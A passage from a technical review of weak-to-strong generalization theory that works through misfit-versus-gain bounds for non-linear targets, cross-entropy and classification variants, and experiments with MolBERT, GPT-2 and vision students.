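The right side is the first two terms of the correction that Charikar and colleagues derive, and their third term disappears.

The difference can decide whether the bound is of any use. Take again an ε of 0.01, an in-span error of 0.05 and an out-of-span error of 0.04. The triangle-inequality correction is

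2 × 0.01 + 2√(0.01 × 0.09) + 2√(0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.125.

The misfit depends on how the out-of-span error aligns with the residual. The table shows three cases for the target x₁ + 0.1·x₁·x₂. In all three, the in-span error is about 0.224·x₂ and the true gain is 0.03.

| Out-of-span error | Misfit | Lower limit from triangle inequalities | Interval M ± 2√(εM) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2·x₁·x₂ | 0.09 | −0.035 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
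| 0.2·x₃ | 0.05 | −0.075 | 0.005 to 0.095 |
| −0.2·x₁·x₂ | 0.01 | −0.115 | −0.01 to 0.03 |

The triangle-inequality bound guarantees no gain in any row. The interval guarantees a gain in the first two rows, where the misfit is above 0.04. In the first row, the guaranteed gain equals the true gain. In the third row, the misfit is smaller than the true gain, and someone who saw only the weak labels and ε could not tell that the student had improved.

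Xu and colleagues' inequality for one fixed supervisor has the same form but uses the student's entire error in place of ε. In the second row that error is 0.06, so their inequality subtracts about 0.11 from the misfit instead of 0.045. The difference comes from the student's in-span error. For a linear class, this error is orthogonal to g − s, so it adds nothing to the inner product.

For the previous section's weak labels, x₁ + 0.3·x₂ + 0.4·x₃, the 4ε rule guarantees a gain when ε is below about 0.04, up from about 0.008.

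### When the cost is ε and when it is √ε

The exact formula subtracts ε, while the interval subtracts up to 2√(εM), which is larger whenever the misfit M is above ε/4. Both are correct because they compare the actual situation with two different linear ones.

The first comparison keeps the supervisor's mistakes fixed. Let the target be x₁ + 0.1·x₁·x₂ and the labels x₁ + 0.1·x₁·x₂ + 0.2·x₃. The supervisor's only mistake is 0.2·x₃, and the gain is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. If we delete the product term from both the target and the labels, the supervisor makes the same mistake about a linear target, and the gain is 0.04, which is larger by exactly ε.

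The second comparison keeps the weak labels fixed and changes only the target. The labels are x₁ + 0.2·x₁·x₂, and the student learns x₁ from them. If the target is x₁, the supervisor's error is 0.04, the student's is zero, and the gain is 0.04. If the target is x₁ + 0.1·x₁·x₂, both models have an error of 0.01, and the gain is zero. The residual is as small as before, but it has removed the full 2√(0.01 × 0.04) = 0.04.

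A small residual can remove a gain without raising the student's error much. In the second comparison, the student's error rose by only 0.01. The other 0.03 of the lost gain came from the supervisor, whose error fell from 0.04 to 0.01 because part of its apparent mistake was correct. For any linear class, moving the target from f_V to f raises the student's error by exactly ε, and any further loss of gain comes from the supervisor being more accurate than its misfit suggested.

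Someone choosing between the student and using the supervisor's labels directly needs to know the sign of the gain. If they know only the misfit, they have to rely on the second comparison, where the residual contributes √ε. Someone who will use the student in any case needs to know only the student's own error, to which the residual contributes ε.

### Which supervisors are dangerous

The sign of ⟨r, q⟩ decides whether the misfit overstates or understates the gain, so it matters how much of the missing nonlinear part the weak labels contain. Write

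q = c·r + u,

where u is orthogonal to r. The number c is the strength at which the supervisor reproduces the part of the target that the student cannot express. It is 0 if the labels leave that part out, 1 if they have it right, and 2 if they double it. Everything else that the student drops goes into u. Substituting into the formulas for the misfit and the gain gives

M = ‖u‖² + c²·ε

G = M − 2c·ε = ‖u‖² − c·(2 − c)·ε.

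The table applies this to several supervisors. The target is x₁ + 0.1·x₁·x₂ throughout, the features are x₁ and x₂, and ε is 0.01.

| Weak labels | c | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Misfit | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁ + 0.3·x₂ + 0.1·x₁·x₂ | 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| x₁ + 0.2·x₁·x₂ | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 |
| x₁ + 0.5·x₁·x₂ | 5 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
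| x₁ + 0.1·x₁·x₂ + 0.5·x₃ | 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| x₁ + 0.5·x₃ | 0 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| x₁ − 0.1·x₁·x₂ | −1 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In the first row, the supervisor matches the nonlinear part of the target exactly and errs only on x₂, which the student can represent. The student reproduces the error on x₂ but cannot reproduce the nonlinear part. Its misfit equals ε and its gain is −ε, the worst possible result. Someone who assumed the target was linear and applied the basic theorem would expect an improvement of at least 0.01.

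The supervisor in the second row doubles the nonlinear part. The misfit is then 4ε and the gain is zero, so this example shows that the 4ε threshold is exact. If the supervisor enlarges the nonlinear part further, the student improves on the supervisor, because dropping that part is then more accurate than keeping the enlarged version. But the misfit still exceeds the gain by 2c·ε, which is 0.10 in the third row.

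In the fourth row, the supervisor again captures the nonlinear part correctly, but it also makes a large mistake that the student cannot copy. The residual reduces the gain from 0.25 to 0.24, or by 4%. In the fifth row, the supervisor makes the same large mistake and captures none of the nonlinear part, so the misfit equals the gain, as it would for a linear target.

The risk therefore comes from supervisors that share or exaggerate the part of the target that the student cannot express. The student does worse than its supervisor only if c is between 0 and 2 and the remaining dropped error ‖u‖² is smaller than c·(2 − c)·ε. That product is never more than ε, so the student always gains when the supervisor's unrelated out-of-span error exceeds ε. Exaggeration beyond a factor of 2 cannot cause a loss, but it makes the misfit a poor estimate of the gain.

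The lower end of the interval is an extreme case, reached only when the supervisor's whole unexplained part lies in the direction of r, with strength c = √(M/ε). For a misfit of 0.25 and an ε of 0.01, c is 5, so the supervisor must overstate the missing term fivefold and make no other out-of-span mistake. If the labels contain the missing term at no more than its true strength, with c between 0 and 1, the gain is at least M − 2ε, so a misfit above 2ε guarantees an improvement.

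That range is plausible for a supervisor trained on plenty of correct labels. In an example with independent coordinates, such a supervisor learns the full product term if the product is among its features and none of it otherwise. A penalty on the weights gives a result in between. A supervisor trained on a small or noisy sample could overshoot. Weak labels and a value for ε do not determine c, so M − 2ε, unlike M − 2√(εM), depends on an assumption about how the supervisor learned.

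If many supervisors of varying quality are right on average about the nonlinear part, their values of c average 1, and the average gain is the average misfit minus 2ε. This explains the 0.02 difference between misfit and gain in the earlier example with random supervisors.

Charikar and colleagues produced a case close to the first row when they swapped the two models in their synthetic experiments, giving the supervisor features from an eight-layer network and the student features from a two-layer one. The supervisor was nearly correct, so c was close to 1 and almost everything the student dropped was true. The plots of gain against misfit mirrored the original ones, with a larger misfit now meaning a larger loss.

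The same problem affects a rule that Charikar and colleagues suggest for choosing among students trained by different supervisors. The rule picks the student for which the supervisor's error minus the misfit is smallest. It picked the best student on two of their three molecular datasets. For a linear class, the student's true error is that difference plus 2c·ε. The rule leaves out the 2c·ε term, so it favours supervisors that exaggerate the nonlinear part.

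Suppose one supervisor's labels are x₁ + 0.2·x₂ and another's are x₁ + 0.3·x₂ + 0.5·x₁·x₂, with the same target as in the table. The first supervisor has an error of 0.05 and a misfit of zero, so the difference is 0.05. The second has an error and a misfit of 0.25 each, so the difference is zero. The rule therefore picks the second supervisor's student, even though its true error is 0.10 and the first student's is 0.05.

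Adding features so that the target becomes exactly linear does not always help either. If the student gains r as an extra feature, it learns r with the coefficient c that it has in the weak labels, and the student's error changes from ‖e_in‖² + ε to ‖e_in‖² + (c − 1)²·ε. The error falls by ε when c = 1, because the labels then contain the nonlinear part correctly. It stays the same when c = 0, because the labels then contain no r component. With the labels x₁ + 0.5·x₁·x₂, the student now reproduces its supervisor exactly, so its error rises from 0.01 to 0.16 and the gain falls from 0.15 to zero.

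## Does approximate linearity mean the same thing in classification?

The bounds so far measure error as a squared difference between numbers. Most weak-to-strong experiments train classifiers, which output a label or the probability of a label. A concept can be approximately linear for a classifier in several senses, and different theorems use different ones.

### Three kinds of near-linearity

Let every label be +1 or −1, and let p(x) be the probability that input x has the label +1. The concept could have any of these properties:

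- a linear decision boundary: the sign of some linear function of the features gives the likelier label for almost every input
- linear log-odds: log(p/(1 − p)) is close to a linear function of the features
- a small ε: the average label, 2p − 1, is close in mean square to a linear function of the features

Logistic regression assumes linear log-odds. It turns a linear score z into the probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

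The table shows that some of the three properties can hold when others fail. In the first three rows, the only feature is x, which has a standard Gaussian distribution. In the fourth row, x₁ and x₂ are the ±1 coordinates from the earlier examples.

| Probability of the label +1 | Linear boundary? | Linear log-odds? | ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | Yes | Only in the limit of infinite weights | 0.36 |
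| 0.9 if x > 0, otherwise 0.1 | Yes | No | 0.23 |
| σ(4x) | Yes | Yes | 0.10 |
| 0.5 + 0.05·x₁·x₂ | No | Off by 0.2 everywhere | 0.01 |

In the first row, the label is sign(x), so a linear rule classifies every point correctly. The best linear fit to the label is √(2/π)·x, or about 0.80·x. It explains 2/π of the label's mean square and leaves ε = 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, unexplained.

The 4ε rule is then useless, because it requires a misfit above 1.45. The misfit to ±1 labels cannot exceed 1, because a student that always outputs zero has a misfit of 1. So for any concept with ±1 weak labels, the rule can guarantee a gain only if ε is below 0.25.

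A student can be more accurate than its supervisor and still have a higher squared error. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 5% of inputs, independently of x. The student learns approximately 0.72·x, whose sign is always correct, so the error rate falls from 5% to zero. But the squared error rises from 0.20 for the supervisor to 0.37 for the student. Li and Cai's identity gives the same result, since subtracting an ε of 0.36 from the out-of-span error of 0.19 leaves a gain of −0.17.

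The fourth row shows the reverse case. The average label is 0.1·x₁·x₂, so ε is only 0.01, but the likelier label is the sign of x₁·x₂. No linear rule matches that sign on more than three of the four input combinations, even with a constant term. The best linear rule still loses little accuracy because the labels are almost random. It is right 52.5% of the time, compared with 55% for always choosing the likelier label. In general, if a probability estimate has a root-mean-square error of δ, choosing the label it makes likelier is at most 2δ less accurate than the best possible rule.

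The second row has a linear boundary, but its log-odds jump from −2.2 to 2.2 at x = 0. The best logistic fit is roughly σ(2.3x), which gives a probability of 56% at x = 0.1 and 99% at x = 2. The true probability is 90% at both points. This row also describes a linear rule with each label flipped with probability 10%, so it is relevant to the results on label noise below.

### The misfit inequality for cross-entropy

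Mulgund and Pabbaraju replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence. Take a convex function ψ and draw its tangent at v. The divergence is the height of ψ above that tangent at u:

D(u, v) = ψ(u) − ψ(v) − ψ′(v)·(u − v).

This is (u − v)² when ψ(u) = u², and it is the KL divergence between two probabilities when ψ(u) = u·log u + (1 − u)·log(1 − u). In the second case, the slope ψ′(u) is the log-odds of u.

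Now let f, g and s be the probabilities that the target, supervisor and student assign to the label +1, and let D stand for the average over inputs. If V is convex and contains f, and if s minimises D(s, g) over V, then

D(f, s) ≤ D(f, g) − D(s, g).

The proof is the earlier one with slopes in place of some of the functions. For any f, g and s,

D(f, g) = D(f, s) + D(s, g) + ⟨f − s, ψ′(s) − ψ′(g)⟩.

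The inner product is the rate at which the misfit changes as the student starts to move from s towards f. As before, this rate cannot be negative when f lies in V. Cross-entropy is KL divergence plus the entropy of the true probabilities, which is the same for both models, so the gain in cross-entropy is also at least the misfit.

The theorem's student minimises the reverse KL divergence, D(s, g), whereas ordinary cross-entropy training minimises D(g, s). To see the difference, suppose two inputs are equally common and the true probability is 5% on both. The supervisor gives 2% on one and 50% on the other, and the student can only give the same probability on both. The student's class is convex and contains the target.

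| Training objective | Student's probability | Misfit | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D(s, g), reversed | 12.5% | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| D(g, s), ordinary | 26% | 0.177 | 0.101 |

Ordinary training averages the supervisor's probabilities, while the reversed objective averages their log-odds. A student trained the ordinary way still improves on its supervisor, but by less than its misfit, so the inequality fails. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) traces this failure to the step in the proof where the student moves towards the target. The reversed objective produces a term that is linear in that movement, but the ordinary objective produces a logarithm whose sign is not guaranteed.

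### Why one logistic head is not enough

A logistic head applies the sigmoid σ to a linear readout. The set of these heads is not convex, because the average of two heads is usually not a head. For example, averaging the probabilities from a head with log-odds 4x and a head with log-odds 0 gives a probability whose log-odds are about 1.05 at x = 1 and 1.10 at x = 2. A single head without a constant term would have twice the log-odds at x = 2 as at x = 1. Averaging the log-odds of two heads does give another head, but the theorem requires averages of probabilities to stay in the class.

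Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k logistic heads on the same features. They prove that, once training comes close enough to the lowest reversed misfit,

student's cross-entropy ≤ supervisor's cross-entropy − misfit + O(1/√k).

The proof starts from the ideal student, which may mix any number of heads. The proof then draws k heads at random, with probabilities equal to their weights in that mixture, and averages them. The expected misfit exceeds the ideal by an amount of order 1/k, so some choice of k heads does at least that well. Converting the gap in misfit into a gap in error takes a square root, which gives 1/√k. Halving the error term takes four times as many heads, and the term also grows with the square root of the number of classes. The heads must not give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and limiting the weights within each head can ensure this.

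Training can reliably minimize ordinary cross-entropy because it is convex in the weights of a single head. The recipe's reversed objective is not convex in those weights, so training may get stuck far from the minimum, and the theorem gives no guarantee for a student that does.

The theorem still assumes realizability, which means that a single head must equal the true probabilities exactly, so the log-odds must be exactly linear. The geometric part of the proof also works for any target that is a mixture of heads. If the heads have constant terms, a mixture of three can match the fourth row of the table exactly, although no single head can. But allowing mixtures, like adding features, can also let the student reproduce more of the supervisor's mistakes.

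### What breaks without realizability

If f lies outside the convex class, write f = f_V + r, where f_V is a member of the class and r is now a difference in probability. Substituting this into the identity above gives

G ≥ M − ⟨r, log-odds of g − log-odds of s⟩.

This resembles the squared-loss formula, where the correction was 2⟨r, g − s⟩, but the second factor is now a difference in log-odds and has no upper limit. Suppose r is one percentage point on some inputs where the supervisor gives a probability of 99.99% and the student gives 50%. The difference in log-odds is 9.2, so the correction on those inputs is 0.092. A small probability residual can therefore matter when the supervisor is very confident. The √ε bound of Yao and colleagues avoids this problem only by assuming that no output falls below a fixed γ.

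The inequality can fail so badly that the student does worse than its supervisor. In the two-input example, suppose the supervisor is perfect, so the true probabilities are 2% and 50%. The student again learns 12.5% on both inputs, with a misfit of 0.223. Its KL error is 0.244 and the supervisor's is zero, so the gain is −0.244.

Even when realizability holds, the theorem guarantees lower cross-entropy but not higher accuracy. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 51% on 99% of inputs and one in a million on the rest has an accuracy of 99% and a cross-entropy of 0.80. A model that gives the correct label a probability of 49% on every input has an accuracy of zero but a lower cross-entropy, 0.71.

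Yao and colleagues bound the difference between the student's calibration error and its supervisor's, without any assumption about linearity. Calibration error measures the mismatch between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, here on a scale from 0 to 2. The two errors differ by at most 2√(1 − e^(−M)), where M is the ordinary KL misfit, so a misfit of 0.01 allows a difference of about 0.2 in either direction.

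### When a few labels break a linear rule

Many classification concepts are nearly linear only in the first sense, meaning that some linear rule gives the correct label on all but a small share of inputs. Learning theorists write OPT for the smallest share of labels that a linear rule can get wrong. If the best linear rule disagrees with the concept on a share OPT of inputs and the supervisor mislabels a share ν, that rule disagrees with the weak labels on at most OPT + ν of inputs. The student's training labels are therefore nearly linear in the same sense, and results about such labels apply.

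Finding the linear rule with the fewest errors is computationally hard in general, so in practice training minimises a convex loss such as the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the label times the student's score. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) shows that this can produce a rule with many more errors than the best linear rule, even when the inputs lie at only four points on a line. The following example adds a supervisor to that construction. The true label is always sign(x), and the supervisor is right on 99% of inputs.

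| Input x | Share of inputs | True label | Weak label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.5% | −1 | +1 |
| −0.005 | 49.5% | −1 | −1 |
| 0.005 | 49.5% | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0.5% | +1 | −1 |

A student with score w·x has an average loss of

0.99·log(1 + e^(−0.005w)) + 0.01·log(1 + e^w).

At w = 0, the slope of the loss is about −0.0025 + 0.0050, which is positive. The loss is convex, so its minimum lies at a negative w, about −1.1, and the student's sign is wrong on every input. A constant term would not help, because the symmetry of the data sets it to zero. The student has 0% accuracy even though its supervisor has 99% accuracy and the true concept is exactly a linear rule.

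The correctly labelled inputs lie so close to zero that a moderate w barely changes their loss, so the distant mislabelled inputs determine the fit. Ben-David and colleagues prove that for every convex loss and every ν above zero, some data set of this kind pushes the error arbitrarily close to 1. Least squares fails here too, with a coefficient of −0.50. The squared-loss theory gives reason to expect a poor fit, because ε for this concept is 0.98, which means the labels are far from linear in mean square. The student also contradicts 99% of its weak labels, which anyone could check without the correct labels.

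A margin limits the error rate of the classifier that minimises the hinge loss. Suppose that inputs have length at most 1, and that some weights of length B give a score z of at least 1 on all but a share ν of the labels, where z is positive if the prediction matches the label. For those weights, the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), is zero where z is at least 1 and at most B + 1 elsewhere, so it averages at most (B + 1)ν. The minimiser's average loss is no higher, and each of its errors contributes at least 1, so its error rate is also at most (B + 1)ν. With B = 10 and ν = 1%, this limit is 11%. In the four-point example, B is 200 and the limit is above 100%.

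Ben-David and colleagues show that no convex loss can guarantee a bound lower than about half the hinge loss's. The logistic loss behaves similarly to the hinge loss for large B. The worst case grows with B² for the squared loss and exponentially for the exponential loss.

Realistic features may be better behaved than a distribution on four points. *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* (Ji, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) studies inputs that are spread out in every direction, with bounded density and few extreme values. Earlier work had shown that logistic training on such inputs has error at most of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors. Ji and colleagues construct a distribution of this kind on which the exact minimiser of the logistic loss has error of at least that order.

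Most inputs in their construction fill a disc, and the correct rule is sign(x₁). Two small squares of wrongly labelled inputs keep the learned weight vector from growing longer than order 1/√OPT. With weights that short, correctly labelled inputs within about √OPT of the boundary still affect the loss. A lopsided strip of such inputs tilts the learned boundary by an angle of order √OPT, and the student misclassifies a share of the disc proportional to that angle. If the wrong labels come from a weak supervisor, the student makes more errors than the supervisor once OPT is small enough.

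The construction mainly shows how the error scales with OPT, because the proved error, √OPT/(60π), exceeds OPT only when OPT is below about 0.00003. If the density of inputs also varies smoothly with direction, Ji and colleagues prove that the error is at most of order OPT·log(1/OPT). A second round of training with a hinge-type loss achieves the same order without the smoothness condition. They also cite a proof that no decreasing convex loss can guarantee a smaller order for the family of log-concave distributions, which includes the Gaussian.

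None of these results guarantees that the student will outperform the supervisor. Each limits the student's error to some multiple of the share of labels that break the rule, or to something larger. When the supervisor's mistakes make up that share, a multiple above 1 allows the student to have a higher error than the supervisor.

### Random mistakes can also mislead the student

With least squares and unlimited data, label mistakes unrelated to the input average out. Flipping each label with probability η < 1/2 multiplies the average label by 1 − 2η, so the student's score shrinks but keeps its sign.

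With many other losses, randomly flipped labels can make training miss a linear rule that classifies every example correctly. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, use four examples with two features, all with the correct label +1: one at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ). The rule sign(x₁) classifies all of them correctly. For any flip rate between 0 and 50%, and for any loss in a wide family that includes the logistic loss, they prove that some small γ makes the trained classifier misclassify both copies of (γ, −γ), which are half the examples. A large weight on x₁ would produce a high loss on the flipped copies of (1, 0), so training keeps that weight small. To fit the example at (γ, 5γ), training then increases the weight on x₂ so much that (γ, −γ) is misclassified.

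Random label flips move a problem from the first row of the first table to the second. The boundary remains linear, but the log-odds become a step function, which a logistic head cannot represent. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, therefore attribute the failure to the restriction to linear classifiers rather than to the convex losses. Their argument helps little here, because the student in the weak-to-strong theorems is a linear readout.

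Minimising a loss that is immune to random flips can still produce errors when every label is correct. On the same four examples with γ = 0.05 and no flips, least squares learns weights of about 1.13 and 2.10, which again put both copies of (γ, −γ) on the wrong side. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, show the same problem with the loss 1 − z, which is immune to random flips when the weights have a fixed maximum length. On another linearly separable data set, minimising this loss gives an error rate of 50% even with perfect labels.

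### Bounds that count disagreements

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) counts how often two classifiers give different labels, rather than using scores. It replaces realizability with an assumption about neighbouring inputs, such as paraphrases of the same text. If a supervisor mislabels a film review but labels many of its paraphrases correctly, a student that treats paraphrases alike cannot copy the mistake without contradicting those correct labels.

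The theorem applies separately to the inputs of each true class. It uses four quantities:

- α, the share of weak labels that are wrong, which must be below one half
- d, the share of weak labels that the student fails to reproduce
- β, the share of inputs for which some neighbour gets a different label from the student
- κ, the expansion, which measures how well neighbourhoods connect correctly labelled inputs to mislabelled ones

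To define κ, take any sufficiently large set of correctly labelled inputs on which some student in the class is right and gives all neighbours the same label. If the set makes up a share u of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must make up more than κ·u of the mislabelled ones. Then, provided that d and β are not too large,

student's error ≤ d + α·(1 − 1.5κ) + 2αβ/(1 − 2α).

Without any assumption about neighbours, the student's error could be as high as d + α, where d is the disagreement. When β is zero, the theorem guarantees an improvement if d is below 1.5κα. More disagreement therefore weakens this guarantee, whereas in the squared-loss theorem a larger misfit means a larger guaranteed gain. The expansion assumption already limits how many mistakes the student can copy, so disagreement beyond that raises the bound on its error.

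The target need not belong to the student class. The limits of the class enter through d, because a student that cannot represent the concept will also have trouble fitting mostly correct labels. Let e be the lowest error rate that any classifier in the class achieves on the correct labels. That classifier disagrees with at most e + α of the weak labels, so a student trained to minimise disagreement has d ≤ e + α. If κ is the same for every class and β is zero, then

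student's error ≤ e + α·(2 − 1.5κ).

With perfect expansion (κ = 1), this bound is e + α/2. If the supervisor's error rate is α = 20% and the student class has e = 3%, the student's error rate would be at most 13%.

The class's own error therefore adds to the bound directly, whereas the squared-loss bounds add a multiple of √ε. For the label sign(x), e is zero while ε is 0.36, because only ε counts how far the scores are from ±1. However, the step d ≤ e + α requires training to minimise disagreement itself, and minimising a convex loss may not do that. In the four-point example, the student has d = 0.99, far above what the theorem allows, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

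Lang and colleagues tested the bound on film reviews from IMDb. Their supervisor labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if it occurred less often, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on the features of SentenceBERT, a pretrained text model. The table gives the highest errors and disagreements over five training runs and uses a somewhat tighter version of the bound.

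| True class | κ | Supervisor's error α | Disagreement d | Bound | Student's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews and did slightly worse than the supervisor on positive ones. The bound distinguished the two cases. A student whose only features are word counts could put all its weight on the two words and reproduce the supervisor exactly, so the choice of features matters as much in classification as in the linear theory.

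A second theorem covers inputs that the supervisor leaves unlabelled, which the misfit theorems do not address. It requires each large set of the student's mistakes on these inputs to have enough correctly labelled neighbours, and each large set of the student's correct answers to have enough mislabelled neighbours. On unlabelled positive reviews, the bound on the student's error was 33%, and the highest observed error was 29%.

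These figures depend on κ, which Lang and colleagues could only estimate. Finding the set with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so they trained many students on different samples and took the lowest expansion they found. The true κ may be lower, which would make the valid bound higher. Their procedure also needs correct labels to measure α and to identify the reviews the supervisor mislabelled.

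## What happened in experiments where the target was not exactly linear?

The exact formulas show how much of the gain a residual could remove, but not how much it does remove when the supervisor and student are trained networks. Charikar and colleagues measured gain and misfit on regression tasks, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju did so on classification tasks. Gain and misfit were nearly equal in the synthetic tasks. On most of the real data, misfit was larger than gain, and the reasons are harder to identify.

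### Synthetic networks

In the synthetic test described earlier, the student had the exact features behind the targets, so ε was zero. Two other versions of the test gave the student imperfect features.

In one version, Charikar and colleagues obtained each model's features by pretraining a network on ten tasks, with 2,000 examples per task. The student's network had eight layers and the supervisor's had two. Every task was a linear function of the same 16 true features. They then froze both networks and drew 100 new tasks. For each new task, they fitted the supervisor's readout to 2,000 correct labels, used the supervisor to label 2,000 fresh inputs, and fitted the student's readout to those labels. They estimated the errors and the misfit on another 2,000 inputs.

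The other version skipped pretraining. It used copies of the true feature network with independent Gaussian noise added to every weight. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for the student and 0.05 for the supervisor.

In both versions the gain was "more or less exactly" the misfit. This agrees with the theory but tests it only mildly, because the gain and the misfit must be nearly equal whenever ε is small compared with the misfit. If the misfit is 100 times ε, even the worst alignment changes the gain by only 20% of the misfit.

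The noise levels allow a rough estimate of how far the gain falls short of the misfit in the perturbed networks. When the noise is small, feature errors grow in proportion to it, so the supervisor's mean squared feature error should be about 25 times the student's. Because the supervisor learned from correct labels and its noise is independent of the student's, its labels should contain most of what the student cannot express. This puts c, the strength of that part in the weak labels, near 1, so the gain should fall short of the misfit by about 2ε. If the misfit is around 25ε, the shortfall is about 8%, which is hard to see on a scatter plot.

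When the two models swapped roles, a larger misfit meant a larger loss, so the same misfit can accompany a gain in one arrangement and a loss in the other.

The sizes of the networks do not determine which case applies. Charikar and colleagues also cut pretraining to five tasks with 250 examples each, while keeping the eight-layer student and the two-layer supervisor. The results resembled those of the reversed experiment, with loss increasing as misfit increased. They attribute this to the simpler network learning better features when pretraining data are scarce.

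Another variant applied a nonlinear function (tanh, ReLU or sigmoid) after the linear readout. This makes the student class non-convex, so the theorem does not apply, but the gain still tracked the misfit.

### Molecular properties and negative bounds

For the molecular tasks, the student's features came from MolBERT, a 12-layer transformer pretrained for 100 epochs on a large collection of molecules. The supervisors were two-layer transformers with widths from 8 to 96, pretrained for only two epochs. Each model got a separate linear readout for each of three datasets: ESOL (solubility), FreeSolv (the energy of dissolving in water) and Lipop (how readily a molecule dissolves in fat). Charikar and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of splitting each dataset.

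They concluded from their plots that the misfit describes the gain accurately, but their tables show larger discrepancies. For each supervisor, the tables list the student's measured error and the supervisor's error minus the misfit. This difference would be an upper limit on the student's error if the basic theorem held without corrections. Subtracting it from the student's measured error gives the misfit minus the gain.

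| Dataset | Supervisor's width | Supervisor's error − misfit | Student's error | Misfit − gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESOL | 96 | −0.888 | 1.391 | 2.279 |
| ESOL | 24 | 0.490 | 1.634 | 1.144 |
| ESOL | 8 | 0.262 | 3.420 | 3.158 |
| FreeSolv | 32 | −0.159 | 4.997 | 5.156 |
| FreeSolv | 24 | 6.495 | 6.586 | 0.091 |
| Lipop | 96 | 0.897 | 1.071 | 0.174 |
| Lipop | 8 | 1.196 | 1.240 | 0.044 |

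In all 24 combinations of dataset and supervisor, the student's average error was above the supposed limit.

A negative value cannot be a valid limit on a squared error. It means that the student is further from the weak labels than the target is. If the target were in the student class, the best-fitting student would be at least as close to the weak labels as the target. So either the target was outside the class or training missed the best fit. Charikar and colleagues take the negative values as a sign that the error terms are not negligible.

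The corrections may not be small even when the supposed limit on the student's error is positive. On Lipop, the limit was 0.897, but the measured error was 1.071.

Chance is a weaker explanation for the negative value on ESOL (−0.888, with a standard deviation of 0.431 across the three splits) than for the one on FreeSolv (−0.159, with a standard deviation of 1.025). Noise in the laboratory measurements cannot explain a negative value, because on average it adds the same amount to both models' errors and does not change the misfit.

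To see what the tables cannot separate, suppose that training produces s + Δ instead of the ideal student s, where Δ is a fitting error inside the student class. For a linear class, the misfit and gain of this imperfect student satisfy

misfit − gain = 2cε + 2‖Δ‖² + 2⟨e_in, Δ⟩,

where e_in is the supervisor's in-span error. The residual contributes 2cε. The terms containing Δ come from small samples, a penalty on the weights, early stopping or poor optimisation. If Δ is unrelated to e_in, the last term averages to zero and fitting error pushes the misfit above the gain, just as a residual with positive c does.

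Either cause alone can produce a negative value. In the earlier example of a perfect supervisor for the target x₁ + 0.5·x₃, the supervisor's error minus the misfit is −0.25, entirely because of the residual. Now suppose the student's features are still x₁ and x₂, but the target is x₁, which is exactly linear, and the weak labels are x₁ + 0.4·x₃. A small sample might lead the student to x₁ + 0.3·x₂. The supervisor's error would then be 0.16 and the misfit 0.25, so the difference would be −0.09 even though ε is zero.

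The student features, and therefore ε, were the same for all eight ESOL supervisors, and ε could not exceed the lowest student error, 1.391. If the residual were the only cause of the discrepancy, the supervisor of width 8 would need c to be at least 3.158/(2 × 1.391), or about 1.14, and its c would have to be almost three times that of the supervisor of width 24. The smallest supervisor would have to exaggerate a pattern that MolBERT's features cannot express linearly, and reproduce it more strongly than larger supervisors did. That seems unlikely, so fitting error probably accounts for a good part of the discrepancy.

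The Lipop result looks more like the effect of a residual. The excess of misfit over gain was between 0.04 and 0.05 for widths 8, 12 and 16, and 0.17 for width 96, as expected if better supervisors capture more of what the student misses. But the tables constrain ε only loosely. If c is at most 1 and fitting error is negligible, ε is at least 0.087, and the student's error limits it to 1.071. Results for a student trained on correct labels would help narrow this range, but the tables do not include them.

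The same discrepancies make the rule for choosing among supervisors less reliable. On FreeSolv, misfit exceeded gain by between 0.09 and 6.53, and the rule led to a supervisor whose student ranked fourth of eight.

Charikar and colleagues also tested text regression. In one task, a 110-million-parameter BERT student predicted six scores for essays by English learners. In another, the student was the 335-million-parameter CamemBERT-large, which predicted ratings in French reviews of public services. The gain broadly followed the misfit, but these results appear only as plots, so the corrections are hard to judge. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later reused the MolBERT setup with 150 weak models to test a measure that needs no labels.

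### Classifiers built on GPT-2 and vision models

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first ran a classification version of the synthetic test, using pretrained features and between 2 and 100 classes. Gain and misfit, now measured in cross-entropy and reversed KL divergence, were again nearly equal, though the results were more scattered at 100 classes.

The smallest GPT-2 model then supervised the medium, large and XL versions on four text datasets: BoolQ, SciQ, CosmosQA and Amazon Polarity. The supervisor's readout learned from correct labels on half the training data and labelled the other half for the student. All features stayed fixed. The student was a weighted average of 100 logistic heads with a penalty on their weights, and each result was an average over ten random starting points. In the vision tests, the older network AlexNet supervised ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/8 on CIFAR-10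 and ImageNet.

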